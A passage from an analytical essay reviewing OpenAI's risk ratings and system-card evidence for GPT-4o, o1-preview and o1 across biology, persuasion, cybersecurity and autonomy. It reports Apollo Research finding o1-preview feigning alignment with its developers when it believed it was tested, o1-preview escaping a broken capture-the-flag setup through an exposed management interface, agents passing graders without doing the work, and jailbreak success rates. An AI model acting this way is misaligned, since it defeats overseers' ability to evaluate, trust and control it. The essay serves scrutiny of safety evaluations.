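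Other gaps limited what outsiders could check. OpenAI did not say how many tasks there were at each level, so readers cannot calculate the overall success rate, though a result that rounds to 1% implies at least 67 professional tasks. It did not publish the tasks or say which competitions they came from. Stein-Perlman asked for at least a small random sample and noted that Google DeepMind had shared its own CTF tasks. OpenAI also did not say what score would have counted as Medium.

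### Biological threats: Low

In the main biology test, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o that it had trained to answer dangerous biology questions without refusing. The questions covered the five stages from ideation to release. OpenAI wrote them and their scoring rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work.

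This is the best design of the four. It measures how much the model helps people, which is what the framework's definition refers to. The research-only version comes close to the "worst known case" that the beta promised, and comparing it with the ordinary version would show how much protection refusals gave. In the other three categories, OpenAI said only that it had used "custom training where relevant" and did not describe testing a version trained for misuse.

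The reporting is weaker than the design. OpenAI put the pass rates in a chart without discussing them, and did not state in the text how many people took part or whether the differences between groups were statistically significant. Stein-Perlman read the chart as showing that GPT-4o clearly improved people's performance on these tasks, a conclusion OpenAI did not state. He was also puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts. The similarity could mean that the questions did not test expertise very well.

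If GPT-4o did help, the Low rating needs an explanation, because the imagined Low rating in the December template accompanied a trial in which access to GPT made no difference. OpenAI presumably judged that the improvement was too small for the "meaningfully improved assistance" that Medium requires, or that better answers to written questions would not help much in a laboratory. Either judgement is defensible, but OpenAI did not explain either one. Stein-Perlman had a different reason to doubt that the trial was the right test. He suspected that most near-term biological risk from models would come from something quite different from greater help to users like those in the trial.

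OpenAI also ran automated tests, including one on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in the laboratory. GPT-4o scored 69% when graded on its most frequent answer to each question in ten attempts. Without a score for human experts, or a threshold, this result is hard to interpret, because the model could know far less than a working biologist or more.

### Persuasion: borderline Medium

Persuasion determined the overall rating, and OpenAI reported two studies of it. The first, on text, tested whether articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o could change people's opinions on political topics, and compared their effect with that of articles by professional writers. The AI-generated material was no more persuasive than the human writing overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

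OpenAI did not list the twelve, but the labels on its chart suggest what they were. The chart covers three topics (abortion, the minimum wage and immigration), each divided into liberal and conservative. Two kinds of AI material, articles and chatbots, would give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

OpenAI's statement that the AI "exceeded" the human writing in three of twelve comparisons has two nearly opposite readings. OpenAI may have meant only that the AI's average effect was larger. If the two were equally persuasive, chance alone would put the AI ahead in about six of the twelve comparisons, and in three or more about 98% of the time, so three would be a poor result for the AI. Or OpenAI may have counted only statistically significant wins. If the two were equally persuasive and each comparison had a 5% chance of producing a false win for the AI, three or more would occur only about 2% of the time, so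 three would be good evidence that GPT-4o is sometimes more persuasive than professionals. These percentages are rough estimates because they treat the comparisons as independent, which they probably were not, since the articles and chatbots seem to have shared the same human controls.

In the second study, on speech, OpenAI measured changes in hypothetical party preferences among more than 3,800 people, using audio clips and spoken conversations. The controls were clips made by people and conversations with another person. All participants lived in US states where three election forecasters agreed that the Senate race was safe for one party, presumably so that the experiment would not influence a close election. OpenAI surveyed participants again after a week, then played them clips supporting the opposite side to limit any lasting effect.

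| Speech study | GPT-4o | Human | GPT-4o as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, immediately | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% |
| Audio clip, immediately | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% |
| Conversation, one week later | 0.82% | 1.78% | 46% |
| Audio clip, one week later | −0.72% | 1.19% | None |

The speech results are much more informative than the text results because OpenAI gave the size of each effect. GPT-4o changed opinions less than people did in both formats. Most of the effect disappeared within a week for both GPT-4o and people. Conversations with a person retained about a fifth of their initial effect, and conversations with GPT-4o about a seventh. The negative number for GPT-4o's clips would mean that listeners ended up slightly further from the position the clip supported. This may be noise, but OpenAI gave no margins of error in its discussion of the results.

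The study also addressed a concern from red-teaming, where testers had induced GPT-4o to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud. Some worried that such material would be more persuasive in an emotional voice than in text. OpenAI responded by citing the persuasion ratings, which were Low for speech and no higher than Medium for text.

#### The missing thresholds

OpenAI wrote that it had applied "pre-registered thresholds", under which speech was Low and text "marginally crossed into medium risk". Pre-registering a threshold means writing it down before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards to get a preferred answer. Researchers usually deposit a dated copy of such a plan where others can consult it. OpenAI did not give the thresholds or say where to find them, so readers had to trust that it had set them in advance and that the results fell where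 it said they did.

Nothing in the published text, including the framework's definitions, explains why OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "borderline" in particular. The framework defines Medium persuasion as matching typical human writing or conversation, but OpenAI's text study compared GPT-4o with professional writers, who are presumably better than typical ones. "Not more persuasive" than professionals could mean almost as good, which would put GPT-4o comfortably within Medium, or much worse, which might make it Low. GPT-4o's wins in three comparisons against professionals seem to point to a solid Medium, at least for those topics.

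The Low rating for speech is also hard to derive from the definitions. GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations, and its clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, but the definitions do not specify whether this is close enough to count as typical human persuasiveness. If OpenAI expressed its threshold as a share of the human effect, the threshold for speech must have been above 78%. A reader cannot apply that figure to text, because the speech and text studies used different controls and measured different opinions.

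The "borderline medium" rating gave outsiders information they could not have worked out themselves. It was more precise than the plain Medium on the scorecard and came closer to the finer scale Mowshowitz had wanted. But its precision came from thresholds that only OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had published them, readers could have checked the rating in a few minutes.

#### A disputed higher rating

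Kahn and colleagues reported that, after the launch, an OpenAI safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion and told others at the company that the model might be High. Under the framework, a High post-mitigation rating would have barred OpenAI from releasing the model, whereas the difference between Low and Medium had no practical consequences.

OpenAI responded that it had rated GPT-4o Medium and determined that it was safe to deploy. It confirmed that tests after the launch had produced higher ratings, but attributed these to a flaw in the method. It also said that the model's safe use by hundreds of millions of people gave it confidence in its assessment. Widespread use is weak evidence about persuasion, however, because people may not notice that a chatbot has changed their views and have no particular reason to report it.

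A methodological flaw is a plausible explanation. Persuasion is hard to measure, and OpenAI changed its method between the text and speech studies. A jump from the bottom of Medium to High would also be surprising for the same model. But OpenAI did not publish the later tests or describe the flaw, and no persuasion result in the system card points to High. It is unclear whether the researcher had raised the issue before the card came out. Under the beta, evidence that emerged after a release could change a rating, so a frequently updated public scorecard would have been most useful in a case like this. OpenAI could have listed the new result and explained why it did not count. Instead, the public learned of the dispute from journalists. OpenAI later removed persuasion from the framework, a change that some critics singled out when Fortune (2025) covered Version 2.

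### Model autonomy: Low

For autonomy, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could take the steps a model would need to copy itself elsewhere, improve itself or acquire resources. One task was to build a proxy, a program that passes on requests, for OpenAI's own service, as a fraudster might. Another was to use a cloud computing account it was given to set up an open-source language model that other programs could use. Easier versions gave hints or covered only part of a task. GPT-4o did not succeed in any of 100 trials, although it completed some steps, such as creating security keys and logging in to remote machines.

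OpenAI's staff read the records of these attempts as well as counting scores. They found that in a few attempts that passed the automatic grader, the model had not done what the task required, so the automatic score alone would have been slightly too high. In one case, the model had started a web server that looked right from the outside but had no language model behind it.

Zero successes in 100 trials is strong evidence that the model could not perform these tasks reliably with the tools it had. If the trials were independent, a model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all of them only about 5% of the time. OpenAI also reported no successes in ten trials on machine-learning tasks from METR. This is much weaker evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would also fail all ten about 5% of the time.

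The other results concerned coding and AI research. On OpenAI's interview questions for research engineers, GPT-4o solved 95% of the coding problems at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI added on the web page that the model solved 63% on the first attempt. It got 61% of the multiple-choice questions right when its most common answer in 32 attempts was used. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, it solved 19% on the first attempt.

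These scores support the Low rating less clearly than the zero does. Under one half of the Medium definition, a model qualifies if it can complete well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial codebase. Interview problems are well specified and small, and GPT-4o solved most of them on the first try. OpenAI may have decided that an interview problem is too simple to count as work in a codebase, and the 19% score on real projects supports a lower rating. But OpenAI did not say how it weighed the two results. It summarised the evidence by saying the model could not "robustly take autonomous actions", which relates to the other half of the definition.

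### METR and Apollo Research

Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also assessed GPT-4o, but only after OpenAI had released the text version, so their findings could not have influenced the decision to release it. Stein-Perlman called these assessments better than nothing but thought testing before deployment would have been much better.

METR built a simple agent from GPT-4o and gave it long, multi-step tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use. The tasks covered skills that a model would need before it could spread on its own or speed up AI research, and METR compared the model's performance with that of people working under various time limits. The PDF of the system card lists 86 tasks in 31 families, while the web page lists 77 in 30. According to OpenAI, METR found no significant increase in these abilities over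 GPT-4. This finding appears in the PDF but not on the web page, where a chart shows GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, though the two are consistent if the lead was small. In either version, METR's work gives some outside support to the Low rating for autonomy, because it used different tasks from OpenAI's own tests and added a human comparison that those tests lacked.

Apollo Research looked for abilities that a model would need for scheming, which it defined as gaming the mechanisms by which people oversee an AI in order to achieve a goal. It used 14 tasks and graded each ability by the difficulty at which GPT-4o succeeded:

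| Ability | What GPT-4o had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Answer questions about itself and how it can affect the world | Moderate |
| Explicit theory of mind | Answer questions about what people in short stories believe | Strong |
| Self-reasoning | Notice that a task is impossible unless it modifies itself, then do so | Weak |
| Applied theory of mind | Exploit, maintain or create false beliefs in others to complete a task | Weak |
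| Both combined | Follow its developers' wishes only when under oversight | Weak |

GPT-4o was better at answering questions than at tasks that required it to act on the same kind of knowledge, which it did badly. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Apollo also noted that it had used basic agents and made only a modest effort at elicitation, so better tools might have produced somewhat higher scores. Scheming was not a tracked category in the beta framework, and the scorecard had no row for it.

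## o1-preview and o1-mini: the first Medium rating for biological threats

OpenAI published its next system card on 12 September 2024, five weeks after GPT-4o's. This time it released the ratings and test results together with the models, o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI trained the o1 family by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to work through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering. o1-preview was an early version of o1, and o1-mini was a faster model that was particularly good at coding.

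In the card, OpenAI (2024) gave the two models the same ratings:

| Category | Before mitigations | After mitigations | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | Medium | Can help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Writes arguments about as persuasive as people's, but does not outperform top writers |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Does not advance the exploitation of real vulnerabilities enough |
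| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Does not advance self-exfiltration, self-improvement or resource acquisition enough |

Both models were therefore Medium overall, like GPT-4o, so the overall rating did not show that the biological rating had risen from Low to Medium. As in August, the evidence did not cover the whole CBRN category. OpenAI said it concentrated on biology because this is the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. It also ran some chemistry tests but left out the results.

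Not all coverage of the new rating was accurate. The headline of Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) presented the model as able to create bioweapons itself, when OpenAI had found that it could help experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* included OpenAI's view that non-experts could not use the models to create biological threats. Five days after the release, former OpenAI employee William Saunders testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, he cited the biological finding as an example of a dangerous capability that developers might miss without rigorous testing.

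### Indicators and their thresholds

In the September card, OpenAI explained how test results lead to ratings. The Preparedness team uses "indicators", which map the result of a test to a possible risk level. If a model meets an indicator's threshold, or seems to be getting close, the Safety Advisory Group analyses the data further before deciding whether the model has reached that level.

OpenAI did not publish the threshold for any indicator, though it wrote that the models fell short of "our medium risk threshold" in cybersecurity and "our high risk threshold" in persuasion. It came closest in one persuasion test, where it described results above the 95th percentile of people as clearly superhuman, but it did not say whether this was the threshold for High.

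OpenAI did not say which tests were indicators either, though readers could rule some out. It labelled two of the four persuasion tests "contextual", its term for tests that do not inform the risk levels. It also excluded the high-school hacking tasks from all risk evaluations, according to a footnote.

Leaving room for judgement is reasonable, since a benchmark may contain faulty questions and a model may find a trivial way to score well. The advisory group could still have used its judgement if OpenAI had published the thresholds, and readers could have seen when it departed from an indicator and asked why.

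OpenAI still kept its biological thresholds private a year later, under Version 2 of the framework. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for a High classification, according to its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). OpenAI first answered that it used "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR suggested that a developer could at least show its thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of testing.

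### Identical ratings before and after mitigations

OpenAI designed the scorecard's pre-mitigation and post-mitigation columns so that the difference between them would show how much its safeguards reduced risk. In September, the columns matched in every category because the Safety Advisory Group had set the post-mitigation levels equal to the pre-mitigation ones, OpenAI wrote, "to err on the side of caution".

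OpenAI's own results support the caution. Its main safeguard was training the models to refuse harmful requests. When outside testers used automated methods to rework requests that the models had refused, o1-preview resisted only 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%. Scientists working with OpenAI also found that the models refused dangerous chemistry and biology requests inconsistently. A safeguard that a determined user can defeat more often than not should not lower a rating meant to describe the worst case.

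However, the decision meant that the ratings no longer measured the safeguards. OpenAI did not say what level the advisory group would have chosen without the extra caution, so readers cannot tell from the second column whether the safeguards had little effect or worked well but the group declined to count them. GPT-4o's ratings had also been the same before and after mitigations, but OpenAI had not described that as a policy.

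Readers could learn a little about the safeguards from individual tests. In a simulated fraud called MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another. The unmitigated o1-preview received a payment in 25.8% of conversations. The rate was lower for the mitigated version, at 11.6%, mainly because it often refused to take part. For o1-mini, the rate fell from 14.8% to 0.7% with mitigations. MakeMePay was one of the contextual tests, so it could not have affected the rating.

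In biology, OpenAI had experts compare people's answers with those from the mitigated and unmitigated versions of each model. It published totals only for the unmitigated versions, explaining that the mitigated ones "consistently refuse on certain stages". Those refusals are evidence that the safeguards had some effect, but OpenAI did not publish the refusal rates for those questions.

Giving a model the same risk level before and after mitigations did not restrict OpenAI at Medium, because it could release a Medium model anyway. If OpenAI always did the same at High, it could never release a model rated High before mitigations, however good its safeguards were.

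### The biological evidence

OpenAI published results from seven biological tests. The table gives the results for o1-preview before mitigations, and its last column shows which tests included a comparison with people.

| Test | Result | Human comparison published |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the five stages from ideation to release | Good on the four practical stages, often well above GPT-4o; poor on ideation | None |
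| Expert comparison: 44 biologists compared the model's answers with human experts' answers | Won 72% of comparisons on accuracy, 69.5% on clarity and 74% on ease of carrying out in a laboratory | Experts with internet access |
| Expert probing: six biologists answered questions with the model's help for a week | All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet | No control group |
| Laboratory errands by computer, such as ordering DNA | No successes in three tasks | None |
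| ProtocolQA: 108 multiple-choice questions on finding faults in laboratory procedures | 74.5% | None |
| Cloning Scenarios: 33 multiple-choice questions on copying and combining DNA | 39.4% | None |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting: multiple-choice questions | 69.1% | None |

OpenAI rated the models Medium because they could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat, which matches the framework's definition of that level. OpenAI added that this ability might be an early sign of later developments.

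The expert tests are the best support for this rating. OpenAI compared the models' answers with strong human ones, drawn from the three highest-scoring answers that experts with internet access had given in the GPT-4o trial. GPT-4o won 51.5% of its comparisons on accuracy, about even with the experts, and o1-preview won 72.4%. But a good answer doesn't necessarily help someone who is already an expert. Only the probing exercise tested that directly, and it involved just six experts. If their verdicts were independent, six favourable verdicts out of six are still compatible with only about 61% of all experts finding the model useful.

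Some details of the other tests limit the conclusions they can support. OpenAI used the unmitigated o1-preview to grade the long written answers, including its own, although OpenAI checked the grading against a biosecurity expert's judgement. The mitigated models did succeed at some of the laboratory tasks, depending on the software they had. o1-mini ordered DNA successfully in every attempt with a web-browsing tool and in none without it. OpenAI published no results for an unmitigated o1 model with that tool, which is the combination closest to the "worst known case".

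OpenAI's one-sentence explanation for not rating the models High was that non-experts could not use them to create a biological threat, because this takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". That doesn't quite address the definition of High, which is based on whether a model gives meaningful help to someone with basic training, since a model could help a beginner acquire a skill without replacing it.

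None of the seven tests involved a novice. OpenAI already had a suitable design, since its GPT-4o trial in August had included both novices and experts, but it did not report using that design for the model whose rating depended on such a test. A model can also reach High by enabling an expert to develop a new threat. The September card has no test of that, but OpenAI added one in December.

One outside assessment gives some evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. In an appendix, OpenAI summarised how scientists tested the models on tasks in their fields. They found o1-preview much better than earlier models at explaining biological procedures in a way that was "plausible, thorough, and comprehensive enough for novices". They also found that it could not design DNA constructs without outside tools and failed at basic steps. A clear written procedure may not be enough for a beginner in the laboratory,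 but OpenAI did not discuss the comment about novices when it explained the rating.

### Righetti's analysis

Luca Righetti, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy but was writing in a personal capacity, made the most detailed criticism of the rating. The month after the release, he argued in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the published results did not show that o1-preview fell short of High. He accepted that the rating mattered, since OpenAI would have needed further safeguards before releasing a High model.

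OpenAI was developing a hands-on laboratory test but released the models before it had results to share. It treated ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios as early indicators of laboratory ability. Righetti also included the tacit knowledge test because it bears on practical work. He reasoned that such a test can rule out High only if it is clearly easier than guiding a novice through real laboratory work and the model clearly fails it, since a model could fail a harder test and still be able to guide a novice. If the model passed an easier test, that would not settle whether it had reached High.

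ProtocolQA seemed to him fairly easy by the standards of laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been good evidence. But the released version of o1-preview scored 81%, about as well as human experts with internet access, who scored about 79% according to FutureHouse, the research organisation that created the test. On 108 questions, the difference amounts to about two questions. OpenAI left out the experts' score, and it was unclear whether the model had internet access.

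OpenAI developed the tacit knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific but published no sample questions or human score. Righetti pointed out that even a perfect expert might not score close to 100% on such a test. In one popular benchmark of graduate-level science questions, only 74% had uncontroversially correct answers, and in the virology section of another, only 43% were free of errors. If Gryphon's questions had similar faults, 69% could already be an expert score.

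He also doubted OpenAI's statement that the new models had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o there, since the unmitigated o1-preview scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 66.7%. The gap looks even smaller next to the August card, in which OpenAI reported 69% for GPT-4o on what was apparently the same test, taking the most common of ten answers to each question instead of 32. This result was probably not the reason the biological rating rose from Low to Medium.

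Cloning Scenarios is the one test where o1-preview clearly did worse than people. The model scored 39.4%, about halfway between guessing (20%) and the experts (60%). Righetti objected that the conditions were unequal. The experts had specialised DNA software, spent 10 to 60 minutes on a question and could break it into smaller problems, while the model had to answer in one go without such software. He also questioned the test's relevance, because FutureHouse had designed it to find out whether models could assist professional biologists, and some threats don't involve this kind of cloning.

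A pilot study by the US AI Safety Institute provided some evidence against the objection about tools. The institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software and found "no clear effect" on the cloning test. Righetti reported this himself, but noted that it can take months to learn how to get the best out of a model. He suggested that developers follow Anthropic in forecasting how much better their models might do as techniques improve.

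The test was also very small, with 33 questions. The model's score of 39.4% meant 13 correct answers, the same number as GPT-4o and both versions of o1-mini. Righetti wondered whether the measurement had gone wrong. With so few questions, the margin of error around that score runs from about 25% to 56%. The model was probably below expert level, but the test could not show by how much, or detect a modest improvement over GPT-4o.

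Righetti thought that a novice with o1-preview might do better than the model alone. He read the chart from the GPT-4o trial as showing that novices' scores rose from 20–30% with the internet to 50–70% with the model's help. GPT-4o alone seemed to score near zero on similar questions in September, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the grading in between. Later evidence is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, because the novices did not get the best answers the models could give.

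Righetti credited OpenAI for defining its levels, running the tests and reporting them in enough detail for him to question them. He said his analysis would have been impossible otherwise, and that other companies published much less about their methods. He concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview was High, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either."

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly, though it added expert baselines to its December card. The most substantial response in the comments came from BioLP-bench's developer, whose test also involves finding faults in laboratory procedures. On that test o1-preview scored 36% and experts an estimated 38%, which supports Righetti's reading of ProtocolQA. But the developer warned that such tests gave inconsistent results. GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model scored similarly on ProtocolQA, 53% and 48%, yet GPT-4o scored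 more than twice as high on BioLP-bench. "We might not measure things we think we measure," he wrote. This weakens both sides' use of ProtocolQA, but it weakens OpenAI's case more, because only OpenAI needed the tests to rule something out.

### Later trials with novices

OpenAI's promised test was a joint project with Los Alamos National Laboratory that would measure how much GPT-4o helped both experts and novices with standard laboratory tasks. The published pilot was smaller and used a later model. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten laboratory employees with no experience of such work and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the full o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

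On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. The researchers helped participants who got stuck, and said the study was too small for statistically significant results. The study therefore cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's claim about hands-on skills. It appeared 15 months after the rating, too late to inform it.

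A much larger trial, with Righetti as a senior author, came out two months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from mid-2025. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

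The models did seem to help with parts of the work. 68.8% of the participants with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These models were newer than o1-preview and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. If they did not substantially raise the number of novices who finished, o1-preview probably would not have either, and OpenAI was probably right not to rate it High. However, OpenAI did not have this evidence in September 2024. The trial also suggests that Cloning Scenarios was a better proxy than Righetti thought. Participants struggled to get useful help with cloning DNA because the models frequently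 gave them wrong sequences and materials.

Later events supported OpenAI's description of Medium as a possible early sign. Axios's *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported in June 2025 that company executives expected successors of the o3 model to reach High by helping novices. In July, ten months after the first Medium rating, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025).

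### Persuasion

OpenAI replaced the two persuasion studies it used for GPT-4o with four new tests. The main one uses posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human evaluators rated how persuasive replies by models and people were on a scale from 1 to 5, whether or not they were persuaded themselves. OpenAI then calculated how often a randomly chosen reply from the model would be rated more persuasive than one from a person. A score of 50% would mean the model and people were equally persuasive.

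o1-preview scored 75.7% before mitigations and 81.8% after them, so the version with safeguards was the more persuasive one. GPT-4o scored 78.1%. In August, OpenAI had described GPT-4o's persuasion as only just Medium, but on the new test it was well ahead of the typical person. The models may not have changed much between the two scorecards, but the method had, and the shared label "Medium" concealed this.

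### Autonomy and METR's doubts

For autonomy, OpenAI used much the same tests as in August, and the models again failed the main tasks. As with GPT-4o, staff found that the attempts that passed the automatic grader had left out major parts of the work. o1-preview did better than GPT-4o on interview questions for research engineers, scoring 80.4% on the multiple-choice questions before mitigations, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4o. OpenAI cautioned that these questions represent about an hour's work, while real research projects take months.

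On SWE-bench Verified, the unmitigated o1-preview solved 38.4% of the software problems, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI thought better prompts, more computation or fine-tuning would probably raise the new models' scores.

METR tested the models before their release this time, but had little time. It received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and a later o1-preview on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September. With simple scaffolding, o1-preview did worse than existing public models because it struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. After METR adapted the scaffolding, the model performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. It also made real progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks.

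METR concluded that the models did not exceed the best public model, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". Its reasons, which OpenAI included in the card, were that the models reasoned and planned well, that a small amount of scaffolding work had improved their results substantially, and that many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR believed that more computation or a little fine-tuning would produce higher scores.

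A Low rating implies that the model cannot do what Medium describes. METR ran the only independent tests of autonomy, and they could not support the rating with any confidence. They did not contradict it either, because they did not use OpenAI's levels and the models failed OpenAI's own main tasks. OpenAI did not say how the advisory group had taken METR's doubts into account.

Apollo Research judged o1-preview unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, as it had GPT-4o, but reported stronger abilities in the newer model. In some artificial scenarios, o1-preview pretended to share its developers' goals while it believed it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, of a kind usually visible in its output, but the scorecard still had no row for scheming.

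### Cybersecurity and the near-final model

For cybersecurity, OpenAI again used capture-the-flag tasks, with 12 attempts at each task and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. One task was broken because the target computer had failed to start. The unmitigated o1-preview scanned the network, found a management interface that OpenAI had left open by mistake, and used it to launch a modified copy of the target that printed the hidden text. OpenAI considered this harmless, but noted that the model had acquired extra resources to reach its goal in an unexpected way.

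The scores for the mitigated o1-preview come from two versions of the model. OpenAI ran most of its tests on a "near-final" version and wrote that the released one showed "slight further improvements" on several of them. On the high-school tasks, the near-final version solved 26.7% and the released version 43.0%. OpenAI did not count these tasks towards the rating, but the score on the professional tasks also rose, from 2.5% to 7.3%. Neither version solved any college-level task.

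In this category, the older scores probably did not mislead the advisory group, because the released version scored about the same as the unmitigated version the group had already considered. OpenAI had meant the unmitigated version to represent the worst case, but the released version scored higher on two tests elsewhere, ProtocolQA (81% against 74.5%) and SWE-bench Verified (41.4% against 38.4%).

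OpenAI wrote that the higher SWE-bench Verified score did not change its classification. On ProtocolQA, the near-final version of o1-preview scored below the experts' 79%, at 73.1%, but the released version scored above it, at 81%. OpenAI gave no updated score for Cloning Scenarios or the tacit knowledge test.

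## o1: ratings from a version that was not the one released

OpenAI released the full o1 model on 5 December 2024 with a new system card. The four ratings matched o1-preview's and were the same before and after mitigations: Medium for CBRN and persuasion, Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. The card contained much more evidence than the September one, including some that critics had asked for. But the ratings were based on a different version of o1 from the one OpenAI released. The main clue in the original card was that OpenAI called the tested model "near-final".

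### Expert baselines

In October, Righetti had complained that OpenAI published biology scores without saying how human experts did on the same questions. The December card has expert scores for three tests of laboratory knowledge:

| Test | Median expert | Expert consensus | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 57% | 80% | All above the median, none above the consensus |
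| ProtocolQA, rewritten as 108 short-answer questions | 42% | 57% | All below both |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers | 38.4% (average) | Not given | o1 33–34%, o1-preview 36% |

OpenAI did not define its two baselines. The median is presumably the middle expert's score, and the consensus is presumably the score of the answers that most experts chose.

Measured against the tacit knowledge baseline, the unmitigated o1-preview's September score of 69.1% was about halfway between the median expert and the experts' consensus. GPT-4o also beat the median expert, but OpenAI had rated it Low for biological threats in August, so outscoring the median expert on written questions about practical know-how was evidently not enough for a Medium rating.

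OpenAI obtained the ProtocolQA baseline from 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. o1-preview had roughly matched the experts on the multiple-choice version, but all the models scored below the median expert when they had to write their own answers. OpenAI considered the new format harder and more realistic, and the result supports its view that o1 could not replace laboratory skills. However, OpenAI dropped Cloning Scenarios, the test on which o1-preview had most clearly done worse than people.

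The evidence for the Medium rating was much the same as before. Biologists preferred the unmitigated o1's answers to experts' answers in 75% of comparisons on accuracy and 80% on how easy they were to carry out. Six experts again used the model for a week. All said it sped up their searches, but only two said it significantly helped by providing information they would not have found online.

### Reviews scored on the framework's levels

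OpenAI also introduced evidence that related more directly to the risk labels. Outside experts tried to get help with weapons from the unmitigated o1, and the reviews used the framework's four risk levels.

| | Chemical and biological | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor | Nine experts recruited by OpenAI |
| Scenarios or conversations | 34 | 42 |
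| Low | 12 | 32 |
| Medium | 22 | 10 |
| High or Critical | 0 | 0 (4 initially High) |

The chemical and biological reviews were about new weapons, which no test in the September card had covered. The experts found that o1 was good at summarising published literature on creating and modifying threats, but that it did not significantly help with designing new, feasible threats beyond what existing resources offered.

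This is the most direct support for any rating in the card, because a reader can see how the reviewers' verdicts lead to the label. But the sample was small. If the 34 scenarios were chosen at random, a model that would earn High in 8% of all such scenarios would still have about a 6% chance of earning none in the sample. OpenAI did not publish the scenarios, so outsiders could not judge whether they were demanding enough.

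For the radiological and nuclear reviews, OpenAI trained the experts on its thresholds and checked their understanding with a 20-question quiz. If an expert rated a conversation High or above, OpenAI assigned more experts to review it. This happened four times, and each time the later reviewers settled on Low or Medium.

A second opinion is sensible because one expert may overrate an answer that is easy to find elsewhere. But OpenAI described extra reviews only for ratings of High or above, so a conversation that an expert wrongly rated Medium instead of High would have kept its rating. OpenAI did not say why the four ratings came down.

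The experts were also limited in what they could test. OpenAI used no classified information and wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

### A Low rating inside a Medium one

The mitigated o1 refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High rating in the nuclear reviews, so OpenAI rated its radiological and nuclear risk Low. The same card rates CBRN risk as a whole Medium after mitigation.

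The two ratings are compatible because CBRN combines several kinds of weapon. OpenAI rated chemical and biological threats Medium, and it apparently rated the whole category by its most dangerous part, just as it rated a model by its most dangerous category. But someone who saw only "CBRN: Medium" could easily conclude that o1 gave meaningful help with nuclear weapons. The web version of the card has a scorecard entry for chemical and biological threats, but it gives the Low rating for radiological and nuclear threats only in the text.

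The mitigated o1 also consistently refused questions about certain stages of making a biological weapon, yet the Safety Advisory Group left that risk at Medium out of caution. OpenAI did not explain why refusals counted toward the rating in one case but not the other.

Refusing the original wording of a prompt is also weak evidence about the worst case, because a determined user would rephrase it. On StrongReject, a public test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), o1 scored 72% for safety against the most effective tenth of techniques for each prompt. This shows that o1's refusals could fail, though the test was not specifically about nuclear weapons.

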